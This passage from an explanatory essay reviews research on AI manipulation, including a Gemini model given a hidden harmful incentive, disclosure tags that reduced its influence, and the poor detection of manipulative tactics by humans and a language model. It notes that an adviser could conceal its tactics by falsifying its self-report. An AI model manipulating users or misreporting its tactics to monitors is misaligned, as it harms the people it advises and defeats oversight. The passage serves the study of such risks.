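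Even the lists of tactics give different results for Mara. Shen and colleagues list 17 tactics, including framing an outcome as a gain or a loss. A could count as manipulative on their list, although it contains none of Google DeepMind's eight cues. Their list also includes appeals to authority, with the example of telling someone that leading Harvard researchers have found an approach to be the most effective. An honest doctor might say the same thing if it were true.

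### Telling people about the tactics

*DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (Smith, Eslami and colleagues, 2026) used the same list to test whether people are harder to influence when they can see what a model is doing. 488 Americans asked for advice from a version of Gemini with a harmful hidden incentive. About half used an ordinary chat window. After the model's third reply, the others saw a warning that it could be manipulative. From then on, a tag appeared under any reply that used one of the tactics. They could click on the reply to see the relevant phrase, the name of the tactic, how it might be affecting them and which hidden incentive it served.

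Participants who did not see the disclosures moved 15.3 points towards the belief the model was promoting, from an average of 37.5 to 52.8, while those who saw them moved 3.3 points. After allowing for differences between topics, the disclosures reduced the change by about 12 points (95 per cent confidence interval roughly 8 to 16).

The model's influence therefore mostly failed the disclosure test. In Costello and colleagues' experiments on conspiracy theories, by contrast, a warning barely reduced the AI's effect, perhaps because the AI relied mainly on facts. But Costello and colleagues warned people only of an attempt to persuade them, whereas Smith and colleagues told people that they were being manipulated and pointed out the manipulative words.

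This makes it hard to say why the disclosures worked. Participants may have disregarded bad reasons once they could see them, or they may have stopped trusting the model altogether. Smith and colleagues didn't test the disclosures on an honest model. If the same tags on a full and fair briefing would also have kept Mara from changing her mind, their success wouldn't show that they had exposed manipulation. The experiment also can't separate the effect of the detailed explanations from that of the first warning.

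Participants who saw the disclosures thought the model much less ethical and reliable than the others did. Their intention to follow its advice fell too, but by less. They simply carried on with the conversation in 40.5 per cent of their messages, disputed what the model had told them in 28.4 per cent, and challenged its motives in only 4.6 per cent.

The disclosures were possible only because the model had to record, before each reply, which tactic and incentive it would use, if any. The tags came from that record. Smith and colleagues had first tried to identify the tactics from the text. Two of them labelled 100 replies and agreed only moderately (0.35 to 0.49, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce). A language model's labels hardly agreed with theirs at all (0.01 to 0.11). A company that wanted to hide its adviser's tactics wouldn't supply such a record, and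 an adviser might hide them by filling it in falsely.

### Low stakes and rough forecasts

The stakes in all these experiments were low, for ethical reasons. Google DeepMind's participants could lose a bonus of a few dollars, and the funds and supplements didn't exist. Shen and colleagues avoided extreme harms and measured beliefs straight after the conversation, so they don't know how long the changes lasted. A patient choosing an operation might be more careful than these participants, or too frightened to be careful, so the results don't show whether the effects on her would be smaller or larger.

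The models also predicted individual listeners poorly. Shen and colleagues asked four models to read a participant's first rating and the whole conversation, then predict the final rating. The predicted changes in rating had correlations of 0.38 to 0.46 with the real changes. The best model, GPT-4o, had a typical error of 20 points. Always predicting the average change would have done nearly as well, since the real changes varied by about 22 points around their average. Telling the models about participants' personalities and backgrounds didn't consistently help.

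If Mara's adviser made errors of that size, a forecast of 0.80 after A would still mean about a 93 per cent chance that her credence would exceed 0.5 and she would choose surgery. But a forecast of 0.45 after B would be little use for getting her to take the drug, because she would still choose surgery about 40 per cent of the time. The models also had an easier task than the adviser, because they made their predictions after reading the conversation, while the adviser has to predict Mara's reaction before saying anything.
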